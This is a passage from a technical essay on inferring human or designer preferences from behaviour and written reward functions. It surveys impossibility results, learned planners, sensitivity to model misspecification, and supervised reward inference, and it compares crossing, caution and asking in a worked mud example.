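Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any mistakes. Someone who always walks around the flower bed might want to protect the flowers and plan perfectly, or might want to trample them and always choose the worst plan for doing so. A perfect maximiser of a reward and a perfect minimiser of its negative behave identically in every situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart.

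Every reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

The designer model in inverse reward design has the same symmetry. It multiplies beta by the true value of the behaviour, so reversing the sign of both beta and the true weights leaves every probability unchanged. The method avoids this only by assuming that beta is positive, meaning that designers tend to choose what is better for them. This assumption is very reasonable, but nobody could derive it from the written rewards.

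Preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. "Choose the best" and "choose the worst" are about equally short, so the maximiser and the minimiser score nearly the same. Some absurd explanations are also very short, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants only to do exactly what they do. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not rule these out.

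The paper also argues that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record details such as how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. This conjecture is less convincing, because any program that reproduces the person's behaviour has to contain those details somehow. The sensible explanation could therefore still be the shortest, though its mirror image would be about as short.

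The remaining option is to add assumptions about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic possibility, that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for an algorithm to make sense of everything people have written about psychology, and a pessimistic one, that biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Sammy Martin, in a comment on that post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since some biases affect only one of the two. Comparing a designer's reward function with their ranking of whole behaviours does this. It would have exposed P23's mistake in Hungry Thirsty, but it would not expose a concern that the designer overlooks in both.

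Seeing how someone reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would show which is true. A designer's notes and discarded drafts partly record such steps.

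### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's planner with a neural network. They needed two assumptions to get around the impossibility result. The first was that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. The second was either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's reward in some of the tasks, and they tried both versions.

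The people were simulated, and moved around grids of 14 × 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Five kinds had a systematic bias:

- two overvalued immediate rewards, one of them unaware that it would give in to temptation later and the other planning around it;
- one looked only a few steps ahead;
- one was overconfident that its moves would go as planned;
- one was underconfident.

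Adding an optimal planner made six, and a noisy version of each brought the total to twelve. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour. Where some rewards were known, 7,000 of the examples included them. The researchers then measured how much true reward an agent would earn by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
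| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume the person is noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a constraint to keep the planner's behaviour sensible, the network learned almost nothing useful about rewards, even though it predicted the person's moves in new grids better than the other methods did.

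Shah and colleagues still concluded that the benefit of learning was small compared with the accuracy lost by planning with a neural network. When the person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm also beat the learned planners for all five biased people without noise. However, it recovered only 8.7 percent for two of the noisy people and averaged 71.9 percent over all twelve people. Real people are noisy, so the results favour learning more than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least when thousands of examples are available.

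Human errors can even be useful if the method models them correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* cites a 2021 finding by Chan and colleagues that inference can be more accurate when a person is irrational in a known way than when the person is optimal. If someone makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, their choices reveal how much the options differ, while perfect choices reveal only which option is best.

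### Small errors in the model

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inference gets worse as the model's errors grow. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, contains one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about inferring rewards from demonstrations.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the person giving them, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a contrived case in which the model's probabilities are wrong only for the exact actions in the demonstrations, which are the actions the method uses to infer the reward.

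The encouraging theorem rules out such cases by requiring "strong log-concavity". Roughly, as the reward for something rises, the person's choices must respond smoothly and in a consistent direction. Making chocolate more rewarding, for instance, cannot lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where D measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error. To halve the bound on the error itself, D has to fall to a quarter.

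The experimental results were consistent with the encouraging theorem. In small grids and in Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model became more like the simulated person. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to crash the lander because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the inferred reward improved.

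These tests were fairly easy because each had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and the model improved by moving straight towards the right answer. Someone who improves a real model by fixing one bias and leaving another might not see such steady progress. The theorem's condition also fails in some simple navigation problems, and the paper warns that relying on the bound in such cases could lead to catastrophic mistakes without anyone noticing.

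### Why two sets of theorems seem to disagree

Skalse and Abate (2022) ask what a method would infer from unlimited data if its model of people were wrong, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the method assumes that people are optimal, any departure from optimal behaviour can mislead it. If it assumes that they are noisily optimal, it still infers a reward function with the correct optimal behaviour, provided that people choose the best action more often than any other. By analogy, a method that models designers as noisily optimal could tolerate many of them forgetting the flower bed, as long as the reward function they chose most often still protected it. If the most common choice left the flower bed out, more data would reinforce the error.

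That paper also found that a method needs exactly the right discount factor and exactly the right model of how actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that an arbitrarily small mistake in either can cause an error of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviours identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The earlier paper had presumed that nearly right values would give nearly right rewards.

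The courtyard example shows how this can happen. Potential-based shaping, which gives each state a value Φ, never changes the best behaviour if the shaping and the planning use the same discount factor. Suppose the designer discounts at 0.9 but the method assumes 0.91. The method cannot distinguish the unshaped reward from one with Φ = 1,000 at the gate, because both explain the designer's route equally well. If it infers the shaped one, the reward is 910 for reaching the gate, −90 for each further step there, and −1,000 for leaving. Discounted at 0.91, these rewards cancel. At the designer's 0.9, a robot that passes through the gate and delivers the parcel gets 910 − 900 + 6.6 = 16.6, while one that stays at the gate forever gets 910 − 810 = 100.

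Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive an error bound that shrinks steadily as the assumed discount factor gets closer to the true one. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out the tie between the shaped and unshaped rewards. They also measure the average error over possible datasets, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward a method could infer.

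They also measure the distance between rewards differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers in the two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but reward opposite behaviour, while weights of 1 and 100 are far apart but reward the same behaviour if there are no other features. This is a good objection, and Hong and colleagues themselves suggest using better measures in future.

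Both teams agree that some tiny errors can do great harm. Whether they do depends largely on which rewards the method allows. A designer who sets weights on five features is very unlikely to have meant a thousand-point bonus at the gate, and a method restricted to those five weights might exclude it. Skalse and Abate accept that some of their results may not hold under such restrictions, but the true reward still has to be among those that remain, which is hard to ensure when the designer has left something out.

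Skalse and Abate also show that a wrong beta does no harm when a method has data on a person's complete behaviour, because the error only rescales the reward. A method that has just one written reward still needs beta to determine how much confidence to place in its conclusions. In the mud example, lowering beta made the method assign a much lower probability to mud being harmless.

Neither team studied written rewards, but f is easy to vary in the forgetting model. After Alice writes a reward function that ignores mud, the odds that mud is harmless are as follows:

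| Assumed chance of forgetting | Odds that mud is harmless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 to 1 |

Confusing 0.5 with 0.6 makes little difference, so even a rough estimate of f would remove most of the error here. However, this calculation covers only one feature and doesn't guarantee the same result in general.

### Learning from people whose aims are known

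In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. They train it on many examples of behaviour for which they know the reward. One part of the network condenses a set of behaviours into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

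The researchers prove that, with unlimited data, the network's prediction approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. An agent that plans with this prediction gets, on average, as much reward as is possible given the observed behaviour. The proof assumes a flexible enough network, training that finds the best possible fit, and new people who behave like those in the training data. The method does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone cannot.

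In one test, a simulated robot arm had to infer a pick-and-place task from gestures toward the goal in which nothing was picked up. The score was 1 for bringing the object to the goal and 0 for getting it no closer. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true ones. Three methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less. On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of the method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person.

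The gesture test used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels. In another test, where the demonstrations circled a point away from the goal, the same amount of data gave a score of 0.78 on pick-and-place. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, that score fell to 0.02, although the score on an easier reaching task was still 0.50. When the labelled states did not include places an agent might visit, the network sometimes inferred rewards the agent could exploit. These labels came from simulators, which can produce them with almost no effort.

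The method also returns a single reward function, so it discards the uncertainty that cautious planning needs. In the mud example, a 34 percent chance of losing 2 points would become a definite penalty of 0.68 points, and the robot would cross.

For designers, each training example would pair a written objective with the true one. These pairs could come from several sources, each with a different weakness.

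Researchers could assign the aim, as Booth and colleagues did in Hungry Thirsty. This gives them an exact answer to compare participants' rewards with, and works well for studying errors in adding up rewards. But describing the aim reminds participants of everything in it, which would hide most errors caused by forgetting. Participants could instead discover the aim by playing a game that pays them, then write a reward for it from memory.

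People could also write objectives for their own tasks and then go through a master list, as the business students did. This would capture real omissions, but the items they tick would only approximate what they want. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calls the target in such cases a "deliberative reward", which is roughly the evaluation someone intends after considering everything relevant. Rubric writers could judge new answers without looking at their criteria, and those judgements would serve as the labels.

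Old versions of reward functions and rubrics are even easier to collect, since each correction pairs a flawed objective with a better one. However, designers correct only the faults they notice. Language models could take the designers' role and produce any number of examples, but a method trained on those examples would learn the models' errors instead of people's. On RubricBench, models missed implied requirements far more often than people did.

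Designers may also make different mistakes as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error assumed that a person's behaviour stays fixed, and instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning. A network trained on people's first reward functions might misinterpret the ones they write after more practice.

Collecting 1,280 pairs at half an hour each would take 640 hours, and reward functions vary so much that even that many might not be enough. Estimating only f would take far less data. A hundred independent chances to forget something would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. One designer's chances are not independent of each other, so the study would need many designers, but an ordinary laboratory could run it.

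### Staying uncertain instead

A developer who doubts every model of how designers write objectives could treat a wider range of objectives as possible, have the system plan cautiously, or go back and ask the designer.

Widening the range is easiest, since it can be as simple as lowering beta. But lowering beta also weakens the evidence from deliberate choices, as in the mud example, and widening the range changes little unless the system then plans cautiously or asks questions.

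Caution cannot replace assumptions either, because cautious planning works only after something has narrowed the possible reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to a system that treats every reward function as possible. Whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Doing nothing is no safer, because it might be what the person hates most.

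The mud example allows a rough comparison of crossing, taking the detour and asking. Alice loses 2 points from crossing if she minds mud, and 1 point from the detour whether or not she minds it. Let q be the number of points she loses when interrupted with a question, and suppose that she answers correctly.

| Robot's response | Cost if she minds mud | Cost if she doesn't | Average if the chance she minds is 34% |
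|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Plan for the worst case | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then choose | 1 + q | q | 0.34 + q |

Caution does worst on average here unless q is above 0.66, but it limits the loss to 1 point. With lava instead of mud, that limit could easily justify the worse average. The average loss from caution also recurs on every trip, while one answer can serve for many. Asking is better than crossing if q is below 0.34 for a single trip, or below 34 for a hundred similar trips.

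These figures depend on the forgetting model. Without it, the robot would value a question before a single trip at 0.007 points, about a fiftieth as much.

A useful question also has to name the mud or show the robot crossing it. Simply asking people to review their lists did little in the experiments of Bond and colleagues, so "Is your reward function complete?" would probably not help much. In their user study, Merker and colleagues supplied the name of the neglected feature. A robot that has to find the feature itself will sometimes ask about things the designer has already settled, and a designer who gets too many such questions may stop reading them carefully.
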